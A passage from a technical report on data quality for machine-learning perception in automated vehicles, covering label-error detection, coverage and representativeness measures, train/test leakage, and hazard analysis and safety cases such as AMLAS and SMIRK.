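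The proportion of errors left undetected, reported as up to 66%, also depends on which errors are counted. Among clear cases at least 25 pixels tall, this time including "don't care" areas, there were 330 errors. Even at the lowest confidence threshold, YOLOX proposed boxes for 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN for 260, leaving 44% and 21% undetected. The 66% figure includes smaller and less certain cases. A better scoring method could not recover the undetected errors, because it can only rank the boxes that a detector proposes. ObjectLab did much worse than the other methods, even though the researchers had removed its 95% threshold, which would have excluded most of the errors.

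REC✓D saved work. Most combinations of detector and scoring method found 150 to 200 errors with no more effort than the least demanding fully manual procedure. Drawing a box by hand took 44 to 104 seconds, depending on the procedure, while annotators only have to review a box drawn by a detector.

The cheapest version of the review, which asked eleven people only whether the object was a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. The researchers conclude that low-quality correction adds more errors than it removes. One reason is that a small group can reverse a close vote. If 60% of all annotators would call a figure a pedestrian, a majority of eleven randomly chosen people will still reject it about a quarter of the time, and a majority of 33 will do so about one time in eight. Another reason is that the single question leaves each person to decide whether a seated or cycling person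 is a pedestrian. However, the comparison somewhat favours the two-question version, because the researchers used its answers to build the fresh labels against which they measured errors.

### Errors that a model cannot flag

REC✓D's detectors rarely proposed small people, which the researchers attribute to their scarcity in the training labels. All model-based label checking has this circularity, because a model trained on data that omit a kind of object does not flag the omission.

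Ranking labels by loss can even mislead reviewers. Suppose annotators left out 90% of wheelchair users. A detector then learns to give even a clearly visible wheelchair user a score of about 0.1, by the calculation for missing labels in the previous section. An unlabelled wheelchair user has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and falls to the bottom of the list. A labelled one has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.3, and appears near the top as a suspected spurious label. A developer who deletes the top suspects without review would remove the few correct labels, leaving no wheelchair users labelled.

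Checking each example with a model that was not trained on it does not help find these missing labels, because every part of the dataset omits the same kinds of people. Even scattered errors in the training labels make a model worse at finding wrong labels. When Schubert and colleagues introduced errors into a fifth of the labels used to train their detector, its best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding label errors in BDD100K fell from 0.57 to 0.36. With a larger network, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.28.

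To escape the circularity, a check needs information that does not come from the same labels:

- People can search a random sample of whole images without seeing the model's boxes. This also gives an estimate of how many objects remain unlabelled. But if the instruction excludes wheelchair users, several annotators can follow it and agree on the same omission.
- Some recordings have an independent record of what was present. The makers of *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, compared their lidar-based labels with the simulator's own record of which pixels belonged to vehicles, and set the pass marks before seeing any results. Most vehicles missing from the labels were distant ones that returned fewer than five lidar points. Real streets offer no such complete record.
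- Gaps in a labelled track are visible without a detector. If a cyclist has a label in frames 1 to 4 and 6 to 9, frame 5 needs checking. A cyclist whom annotators never labelled leaves no gap.

Using a second sensor or a detector trained on another dataset only partly avoids repeating the labels' omissions. Camera and lidar detectors trained on the same labels learn the same omissions, and another dataset may omit the same kinds of people. Human searches also miss things, as the motorcycle in Kang's audit shows, so developers have reason to combine them with a model.

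### A sound correction process

Once reviewers have confirmed some errors, developers should look for the cause before changing individual labels. The REC✓D annotators, for example, differed over whether a box should include the hidden parts of a person. Either choice can be right, depending on the component's task. If the instruction was unclear, developers need to rewrite it so that the same errors don't recur in the next batch. They also need to recheck all the labels it could have affected, including those that no method flagged.

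Developers also need to guard against reviewers' tendency to accept a proposed class. Penquitt and colleagues used a statistical correction that reduced this tendency by up to about half. Developers can measure the tendency in their own data by showing reviewers some boxes without a proposed class.

The test labels should be corrected first, by people who don't use suggestions from the type of model under test. Chachuła's team applied the top 20% of its method's suggested corrections to both the training and validation labels, then trained a detector called Faster R-CNN. The detector's mean average precision rose from 0.316 to 0.366 on COCO and from 0.310 to 0.452 on Waymo data. But Faster R-CNN had also generated the suggestions, which removed about a quarter of the boxes from the Waymo validation set. The detector may have scored better partly because the labels for objects it could not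 find had been removed.

Chachuła and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias could explain the gains. When they kept only suggestions that matched a human revision, the Waymo score was 0.315, barely above the original. With the human-revised labels alone, the score fell to 0.237. They suggest this was because the revised labels included harder objects, but people had reviewed only 12% of the images, so the size of the drop remains puzzling.

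Developers have to keep each version of the labels and the labeling instructions that produced it. They can then score the old and new detectors on the same corrected test set, so that a change in the test can't explain a difference in scores. When they retrain, they should change only the labels and repeat the training several times, because even two runs on identical data can produce different detectors. Before accepting the new detector, they should compare its miss rates with the old one's for each object class and condition, at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses.

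Safety standards give little detail on how to find and correct wrong labels. According to Chachuła and colleagues, the draft of ISO 21448 that they examined recommended only a review of the labelling process. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires an acceptably low rate of mislabelled data, but there was no standard protocol for reviewing labels.

### Measured gains

Correcting scattered label errors usually raises average scores only slightly. Schubert's team trained detectors on BDD100K with its original labels and again after damaging a fifth of them. The damage lowered mean average precision from 52.1% to 50.3% for one network and from 56.8% to 52.9% for another, so repairing every damaged label would recover two to four points. Northcutt and colleagues report a moderate improvement from cleaning ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, before training.

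Kang's team found that Fixy worked better with a detector trained on the programme's own audited data than with one trained on Lyft's public labels. The team attributes this mainly to cleaner labels, but the datasets also came from different sensors, so other causes are possible.

The larger gains on KITTI, described in the previous section, came with a change in which objects were labelled. None of these teams reports how many half-hidden or seated people a detector missed at a fixed threshold before and after label correction.

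Corrected test labels are useful even if nobody retrains the detector. Penquitt and colleagues found that new labels changed detectors' scores considerably but left their ranking largely the same. A team using the old labels would therefore usually have chosen the same detector, but it could have badly misjudged how many objects that detector missed.

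## Measuring coverage, filling gaps and keeping test data independent

Even with perfect labels, a test cannot show how a detector behaves in conditions that nobody recorded. To find those conditions, developers first have to describe the ODD in terms they can count.

### Parameters and cells

An ODD usually begins as a list of operating conditions. Developers turn each condition into a parameter, such as light or rainfall, and divide its range into levels. Each combination of levels, such as dusk with heavy rain on a motorway, is a cell, and a cell with no examples is a gap.

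*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the operating conditions of VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, into cells. It uses 100 levels for the difference in altitude, 32 for each of the two aircraft's vertical speeds, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest and 9 for the previous advice, which gives 55,296,000 cells.

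The team excluded most of those cells from the count. The other aircraft always flew level in the simulations, and the team left out the previous advice, which reduced the total to 192,000. They then removed cells they judged could not lead to a conflict. The aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a conflict means passing within 100 feet vertically. Ten seconds before the closest point, another aircraft is therefore relevant only if it is within about 633 feet vertically (100 + 3,200 × 10/60). The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The 1.97 million rows of simulation data filled 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.6%.

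Stefani and colleagues hold that these exclusions lose no safety-relevant combination. Their claim assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the component never orders a reversal when two aircraft are safely moving apart, which is an error worth testing for. A filled cell is also weak evidence, because a single row can fill it even if the advice in that row was wrong. The count is mainly useful because it lists 74,415 empty cells, which developers can turn into new simulations.

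### Counting pairs instead of full combinations

A road scene has more parameters than an encounter between two aircraft. If six of them, such as light, weather, road type, type of road user, distance and occlusion, have five levels each, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Some of these would be very hard to find on a real street.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every level of each parameter occur at least once with every level of each other parameter. Six parameters with five levels each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 375 combinations to cover. One image covers 15 of them, so 25 well-chosen images can cover them all.

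Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed measuring data coverage for learned components by counting pairs of parameter levels instead of full combinations. They calculate that 20 parameters with three levels each give almost 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. Developers can also rule out impossible combinations and give important levels more weight. If "night" and "child" each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of children at night.

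Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three conditions. A dataset can contain children at dusk, children in rain and rain at dusk, but no children in rain at dusk. The 25 images in the example cover at most 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three levels. If a detector fails only when three conditions coincide, a test set with 100% pairwise coverage may never trigger the failure.

A coverage count leaves out any parameter that the developers did not list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from earlier work that help to distinguish gaps in the recordings from missing categories. One is the share of the operational design domain (ODD) that the recordings cover, and the other is the share of the recordings that fits the developers' categories. If many recordings fit no category, the list of categories is probably incomplete.

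Developers can also compare two datasets directly. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a measure of the proportion of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If recordings from service contain 300 pairs and 30 of those are missing from the training data, the result is 0.1.

### How much recording a rare condition needs

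If a condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 frames and the frames are independent, the chance of never recording it in *n* frames is

(1 − 0.0001)*ⁿ*

The chance of having no examples is 37% after 10,000 frames and still about 5% after 30,000. At 30,000 frames, there is therefore a 95% chance of having at least one example, but one is far too few to measure a miss rate.

Consecutive video frames provide much less evidence than independent ones. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames last less than 17 minutes, and a drive that starts in clear weather will usually still have clear weather 17 minutes later. A rough correction is to count each 10-second stretch as one independent observation. The 30,000 frames are then only 100 observations, and the chance of missing the condition is 99%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 30,000 such stretches, which is 83 hours of driving or 9 million frames. For fog,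 which can last all morning, a whole drive may count as only one observation.

### Comparing proportions

To judge whether data are representative, developers need to know how often each condition occurs in operation. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a method that takes these frequencies from weather services, traffic counters, maps and accident databases. These sources cover traffic in general, so they may not match the roads where a particular system will run.

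The chi-square test compares the number of examples observed at each level, *O*, with the number expected from the target, *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Suppose 10% of frames should show dusk and 10.1% do. With 10,000 frames, χ² is 0.11, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two levels. With 2 million frames, the same harmless difference gives a χ² of 22.2, and the dataset fails the test. Cramér's V removes this effect by dividing χ² by the number of frames *n* and taking the square root, √(χ²/*n*), which gives 0.003 in both cases.

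EASA's guidance suggests the chi-square test, among other methods, but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found it unusable on their simulation data. The test rejected even the time to the closest point, which matched its target almost perfectly (V = 0.0013). They attribute this to the size of the dataset. The test also requires independent observations, which successive rows from one encounter are not.

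The researchers used Cramér's V instead, together with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises levels that the target includes and the data lack. For the difference in altitude, the V of 0.17 counted as good on the team's own scales, but the divergence of 1.04 counted as a failure. The data covered 90% of the levels but were concentrated near zero, while the target was a broad bell curve that the team had assumed. The researchers acknowledge that realistic encounters probably cluster at small differences, so neither result is very informative until the target comes from recorded flights.

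For a continuous quantity such as distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares in operation and in the dataset. If 30% of pedestrians in operation are within 20 metres of the car but 45% of those in the dataset are, the gap at that distance is 0.15. Large datasets are a problem here too, because with 2 million independent observations even a gap of 0.001 is statistically significant. The test also handles only one quantity at a time.

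### Comparing images

Testing individual pixels would be pointless, so researchers pass images through a network trained for another task and compare its internal values, called features. The best-known measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), treats the features of each dataset as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean, *μ* or *ν*, and a matrix of variances and covariances, *A* or *B*:

FID = |*μ* − *ν*|² + Tr(*A* + *B* − 2(*AB*)^½)

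Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical distributions have a distance of zero, but estimates from real images are less exact. The standard estimate has a substantial bias that depends on the number of images, according to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026). *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that resizing the same images differently can shift the estimate by several points. The choice of feature network also affects it.

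A small distance is also poor evidence of safety. A child 40 pixels tall fills little of a street image and may barely affect the image's features. Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, calculated such distances for sets of artificial images, then used the images to train detectors for pedestrians, traffic signs and potted plants. The link between the distance and the detector's score varied strongly from task to task, and many apparent links weakened once they allowed for the number of artificial images.

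Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which of two datasets an example came from. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to road-test logs, which record vehicle movements and road features. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference. If its true accuracy is 65%, at least 30% of one dataset would have to change to match the other. The scenes that the classifier sorts most confidently show where the datasets differ. With camera images, the difference might be only a change in colour balance, so a person still has to look at those scenes.

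For EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, Airbus Protect and two French partners tried a range of methods on aviation data. They found none that measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all the results needed expert interpretation.

### When completeness and representativeness conflict

Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A representative test set of 10,000 pedestrians then contains ten wheelchair users, and a single miss changes their miss rate by 10 percentage points. Adding 490 more makes the rate measurable, but wheelchair users then make up almost 5% of the test set, so the set is no longer representative. The MLEAP project considers this trade-off unavoidable, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them.

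One solution is to use a test set with natural proportions to estimate the overall miss rate, and separate enriched sets to measure performance in each rare condition.

The other solution is to keep one enriched dataset and weight each example by π(*g*)/*p*(*g*), the share of its condition *g* in operation divided by that condition's share in the dataset. If the detector misses 30% of wheelchair users and 4% of everyone else, its overall miss rate on the enriched dataset is 5.2%. Weighting corrects this to 4.03%, the rate to expect in operation. The 30% miss rate for wheelchair users barely affects that overall rate, so developers need to report both.

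Weights cannot replace missing examples. If a condition makes up 10% of operation but has only ten test examples, one additional miss raises the weighted overall miss rate by one percentage point. If the condition has no examples, it has no test result to weight. Lu and colleagues show that weighting improves an estimate only if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds.

### Leakage between training and test data

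A test set can have the right conditions in the right proportions and still give a misleading score if its examples are too close to the training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this for online mapping, in which a learned component uses a car's sensor data to draw the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car.

The makers of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 had divided their recordings by time. This is reasonable for testing moving-object detection, since the same car seldom appears in the same place twice. But the recording vehicles drove along the same streets repeatedly, so a mapping model could learn a street during training and reproduce it in the test. The researchers made new splits that kept training and test locations apart, then retrained the models. The table gives results for MapTRv2, a leading method, with camera input.

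| Dataset and split | Test samples within 5 m of a training sample | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 85.5% | 72.7 |
| nuScenes, separate places | 1.1% | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2, original | 41.9% | 65.3 |
| Argoverse 2, separate places | 0.0% | 55.2 |

Keeping entire cities or districts out of training lowered the scores further, to 21.4 and 45.5. Across all methods of this type, the new splits lowered the average score by more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2.

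The new test places could have been harder to map, although the researchers tried to balance the types of neighbourhood. But two other observations suggest that the models had memorised streets. A model trained on the original split drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames mainly helped the model reproduce streets it had already seen.

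Leakage did not greatly change the ranking of the methods, but it did affect design decisions. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split, but showed no significant benefit when the training and test data came from separate places.

The intended use determines how strictly test data should be separated from training data. A shuttle bus that always follows one route will drive the same streets in service, so it is fair to test it there on new days. A car sold across a country needs to be tested in new places. In either case, developers should assign whole drives, places or people to one set before cutting the recordings into frames, because splitting the frames at random would put near-identical images in both the training and test sets.

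### Stop signs and railway track

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, combine coverage counts with performance tests. Their paper, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply it to the test data, and add examples if the result falls short of the target.
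3. Run the component on the new examples. A fall in performance means that they have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure, to look for other kinds of defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a network that marks the pixels of railway track in images taken from trains and trams. The network was trained on 4,200 images, and its mean intersection over union on 1,000 test images was 57.7%. The test data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog did not lower the coverage figure. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the mean intersection over union fell to 43.9%.

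Their other component, which recognised stop signs, missed 3.3% of them in the initial test. The labels did not include snow, and with artificial snow the miss rate rose to 32.6%. The researchers then generated images that triggered patterns of internal activity that the test data had not. On those images, the component missed 98.3% of the signs.

Because the process counts a fall in performance as a success, it can favour images that no vehicle will encounter. The last result is especially suspect because the images were designed to provoke unusual activity inside the network. Artificial fog or snow laid over a clear picture may also be easier or harder to see through than real weather. Sahu and Carlan accept that someone must check whether artificial cases can occur in the ODD, and they intend the process for newly recorded data in real projects. They did not retrain either component, so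 the experiment shows how to find gaps but not how well new data would fill them.

### Filling the gaps

Developers have several ways to fill a gap they have found. The table brings together measured results, including some from earlier sections.

| Remedy | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | Zheng and colleagues increased one weak type of scenario from 4,972 examples to 21,836 | Path error in that type fell by a third |
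| Reweighting | Wilson and colleagues tripled the loss on darker-skinned pedestrians | Gap in strict precision fell from 6.3 to 5.1 points |
| Redrawn street scenes | Qian and colleagues gave Singapore street layouts the look of Boston | Precision in Boston rose from 10.2% to 13.1% |
| Generated images | Marian and colleagues added artificial pedestrian scenes | Precision rose by up to 7.6% of its original value |

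The results are in different measures, so their sizes can't be compared. The evidence is clearest for targeted collection, because Zheng's team kept the total amount of data constant. It is also the slowest remedy and may be impossible for dangerous events.

The 7.6% gain for pedestrians probably overstates the usual benefit of artificial data. It was the best result for that task after Marian's team tested six image generators with seven amounts of artificial data. The researchers ran most of these combinations only once, so luck may account for part of the gain. When the detector had already learned from a large general dataset, as many detectors have, the gains were marginal. People also had to check and correct the labels on the generated images.

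Reweighting and worst-group training take almost no extra effort, but neither adds new examples. Worst-group training minimises the loss in the worst condition instead of the average loss. If dusk has the highest loss, training concentrates on dusk until another condition becomes worse. This method does not appear to have had a measured success in a transport system. EASA's MLEAP project tried two ways of offsetting unbalanced data for a network that helps drones avoid collisions, and neither clearly improved the network's performance on new data.

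Companies with many vehicles can search their recordings for rare cases. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a cycle in which software flags likely mistakes, people relabel those scenes, and developers retrain and release the component. It reports that Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and that Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million driverless miles. It gives no figure for how much either practice improved performance. These searches have the same weakness as model-based label checking, because if neither the software nor a human driver notices a pedestrian, nothing marks the scene for review.

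Coverage counts can guide the search for data to fill gaps. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses combinations that occur in unlabelled data but not in the labelled set to choose what people label next. Developers can also send vehicles to record a known weakness, as Waymo did for school buses. Recordings chosen either way overrepresent difficult scenes, so developers need to weight them or keep them out of the test set used to estimate the overall miss rate.

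### Monitoring after release

The conditions of use keep changing once a component is in service. To detect a distribution shift, operators can compare recent inputs with the training data or with an earlier period, using the same tests as before. If the earlier period falls in a different season, the comparison will mostly detect seasonal differences. Fleets produce so much data that almost any change will be statistically significant, so the size of a change is a better basis for an alarm than its significance.

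The size of a shift in the data does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. If a new type of mobility scooter appears on the pavements, the average image hardly changes, but a detector may miss every rider. Operators therefore also need to label a sample of recent recordings by hand and measure the miss rate on it.

Shifts can also distort comparisons between software versions, the problem Lu and colleagues set out to solve. Suppose two equally good versions each need one intervention per 1,000 kilometres by day and five at night. If the old version did 20% of its driving at night, its average is 1.8. If the new one did 10%, its average is 1.4, so it looks 22% better. Weighting both sets of results to the same share of night driving removes the difference.

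A runtime monitor checks each input as it arrives. Sahu and Carlan added one that looks for activity inside the network unlike that seen during development. In artificial snow, the stop-sign component's miss rate was 32.6% without the monitor and 7.9% on the images the monitor let through. The monitor helped much less with images altered to make the network falsely detect stop signs, where the false-alarm rate fell only from 25.8% to 22.5%.

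The paper does not report how many snowy images the monitor rejected, and the benefit depends on that number. Of 1,000 snowy stop signs, the component alone would miss 326. If the monitor rejected 500 of the images, the component would miss about 40 of the signs in the other 500. The monitor would catch about 286 misses but also discard about 214 signs that the component would have recognised. For all 500 rejected images, the car would need another safe response, such as slowing down or relying on a map.

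## From a data defect to a hazard and a safety requirement

A car that misses a person in one image can still avoid a collision, because it will take more images and may have other sensors or an attentive driver. How much these help depends on why the detector missed the person.

### From missing examples to a collision

Suppose a training set contains very few crouching people, and a car approaches someone kneeling in the road to pick up a phone. The detector gives the person a score of 0.2, but the car acts only on scores of at least 0.5, so the detector returns no box. The tracker links boxes from successive frames to work out where each object is going. It usually needs several boxes to start a track, because a single box is often a false alarm. Since it has none for this person, the planner treats the road as empty and the car does not brake.

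Tracking can break this chain if the detector found the person while they were still walking, because many trackers keep a track for a short time after the detector loses the person. Tracking does not help if the person was already crouching when they came into view.

A lower speed helps if the detector recognises the person late. Suppose it finds crouching people only within 15 metres, the car takes half a second to react, and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 9 metres. From 50 km/h, it needs about 21 metres, so it hits the person at about 32 km/h. If the detector never recognises the person, a lower speed only makes the collision less severe.

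The National Academies recommend that a car slow down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, since it may recognise the object from closer up. This works only if the car detects that something is there. If the detector classifies a crouching person as background, the planner has no detected object to slow down for.

A second sensor may also prevent a data defect from becoming a hazard, depending on how the designers combine the two sensors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake in which a radar detects objects on a collision course and a camera detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if both respond, so the radar cannot make up for a person the camera misses. If either sensor could trigger the brake alone, the car would miss fewer people but also brake more often for harmless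 objects.

### Misses that repeat from frame to frame

If a detector misses each pedestrian in 10% of frames, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is of a kind the detector always misses, such as crouching people, and that it misses everyone else in 9.91% of frames. Its average miss rate per frame is still 10%. But it will never detect that 1 in 1,000, however many frames the camera takes.

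In general, let *s*(*k*) be the share of pedestrians of kind *k*, and *m*(*k*) the miss rate per frame for that kind. If misses are independent within each kind, the share of people whom the detector misses in all *n* frames is

Σ *s*(*k*) × *m*(*k*)*ⁿ*

As *n* grows, the kinds with the highest miss rates dominate the sum. A test that counts frames would give the two detectors in the example the same score, although the second is ten million times as likely to miss a person completely. Developers therefore also need to count the people a detector misses throughout an approach.

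### Sensors that fail together

The same problem affects redundant sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for separate sensing channels, such as one using cameras and another using radar and lidar. If each channel fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*², which is 1 in 10,000 when *p* is 1%.

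Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive what happens when the failures are correlated. For small *p*, the chance that both channels fail is about

ρ*p* + *p*²

Here ρ is the correlation between the channels' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. With *p* at 1% and ρ at 0.6, the probability that both channels fail is about 0.6%, or 60 times the figure for independent channels.

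To measure this correlation, they trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while changing one network's design made almost no difference. The separate images still came from the same collection, so they probably shared many gaps and difficult cases. These figures don't apply directly to a camera and a lidar, which measure different things, but they show that separate training does not ensure independence.

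Different sensors can also share a physical weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar software can both confuse with the background. Both might therefore miss someone crouching motionless in the road. Labels that leave out crouching people have the same effect if both detectors learn from them. Other faults arise in the link between sensors. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a calibration fault can shift the apparent position of objects while each sensor still seems to work normally.

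### Looking for hazards in a dataset

Safety engineers use established methods to find such chains before an accident. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes how developers can apply four of these methods to a dataset.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured brainstorming session that chemical engineers began using in the 1970s. The team divides the system into parts and lists the attributes of each. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the team then combines each attribute with guide words such as "no", "less" and "part of" to suggest ways the system could depart from its design. The table applies this method to a pedestrian dataset.

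| Guide word | Departure from the design | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No crouching people in the training images | The detector treats them as background |
| Less | Too few people at night | The miss rate rises after dark |
| Part of | Boxes cover only the visible part of a person | The car overestimates the distance |
| Other than | Wheelchair users have the label "cyclist" | The car predicts the wrong movement |
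| As well as | Test images include streets from training | The test score is too high |

The method can reveal unnoticed gaps, but only in the attributes on the list. If posture is not on the list, no guide word will lead the team to crouching people. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) also warns that success depends greatly on the analysts and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable. Seven guide words and 100 attributes, for instance, would give the team 700 combinations to discuss.

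Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works back to its causes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how engineers connect the causes with logic gates. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, while an OR gate means one is enough. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects a person. For the car to hit a crouching person without braking, the camera detector AND the lidar detector must miss them. Each detector could miss them because its training recordings contain no crouching people OR because annotators left them unlabelled.

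Drawing the tree shows that the same labelling mistake can appear under both detectors and satisfy the AND gate on its own. Engineers who overlook this and multiply the two miss rates will underestimate the risk. Engineers can use the method only after someone has named the hazard. Assigning a probability to a data defect is also hard, as it is for any systematic failure.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from each part or step to the harm its failure could cause. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, adapt it to the development of learned components. Their template lists possible failures, causes and precautions for eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. Under data collection, for example, it includes the risk that a delay can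 leave a model trained on data from the wrong season.

The team rates each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. On scales from 1 to 10, missing crouching people might score 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, giving 320. Slightly blurred images might score 4, 10 and 8, which also gives 320, although only the first failure is likely to kill someone. Developers should therefore look at severity separately.

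Some of the precautions in Torc's template are weak. Its precaution against poorly chosen input features is to document how the data were transformed, which helps people trace the mistake but doesn't prevent it. FMEA can also miss failures that arise from interactions between steps. Schmitt and colleagues say future work still has to demonstrate their method's benefits in a worked example.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find these interactions by examining the decisions that control a process and the information those decisions are based on. Suppose a company's software sends recordings for labelling whenever the detector's confidence is low. The detector classifies crouching people as background with high confidence, so the software never selects them. The annotators label everything they receive, and training runs correctly. Every step works as specified, but no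 recordings of crouching people are added to the dataset. However, STPA produces many such scenarios, needs experienced analysts and makes it hard to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

None of the four methods shows how many crouching people a dataset contains. For that, developers need coverage counts and searches of the images.

### Deriving data requirements

Once developers know the hazard, they can work down to what the data must contain. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method for this called AMLAS, developed at the University of York. It has six stages:

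1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Translate them into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Derive data requirements, then collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and select one.
5. Test the selected model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Test it as part of the vehicle.

At each stage, the developers add an argument and its evidence to the safety case. Problems found at a later stage can send them back to an earlier one.

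Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as an example. Developers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable over a given distance. Suppose the limit is one per 100,000 miles and the car passes 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles. It then passes 5,000 signs in 100,000 miles, so it may miss no more than 1 in 5,000. The camera captures each sign in many frames, and the sign must be detected early enough for the car to brake, so the detector's requirement also depends on the frame rate, the speed and the worst braking conditions. Paterson and colleagues arrive at a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

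Such a requirement is stricter if the detector must reach 95% on each sign separately than if developers pool all the frames. With pooled frames, a detector can pass while missing one sign in 20 completely, for instance those behind branches.

The example requires the model to achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 at all the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This is the weakest step in the derivation, because average precision does not determine the miss rate at the threshold the car uses. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show that a model meeting this figure also satisfies the requirements the figure came from.

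The data requirements follow from the conditions. One is for images of every viable combination of the six features, at most 1,728 in total. Others are for signs found on British roads and for boxes that enclose the whole sign even when something hides part of it. In the example, developers then check the data against these requirements. The images came from Germany, so they have to remove signs that Britain does not use. Too few images showed heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

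A dataset requirement can be easy to check and still fail to control the hazard. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset could meet it and contain no crouching people. Another requirement rejects any labelled pedestrian who is more than 70% hidden. Applied to the whole dataset, it would exclude a child who has only begun to step out from behind a parked car. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, lists the properties a dataset should have, but developers still have to decide which people and situations those properties must cover.

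### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and published the complete safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, where it assists a driver on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could fail to brake for a pedestrian, but the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something else, and the driver would have no chance to counteract that. The table traces the first hazard to the evidence.

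| Step | SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Data requirement | Include all types of pedestrian in the ODD |
| Evidence | A miss rate of 3.2% in independent testing |

The simulator had only eight human figures. To keep the test independent, the team used three for training and three others for the final test: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The full dataset therefore included every type of pedestrian, but the training data contained no children or construction workers. A completeness requirement should specify which sets it applies to.

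On the final test images, the detector alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it gave too many false alarms. SMIRK therefore has a second network, an anomaly filter, which rejects images unlike the training data. The filter cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised the miss rate within 50 metres to 3.2%.

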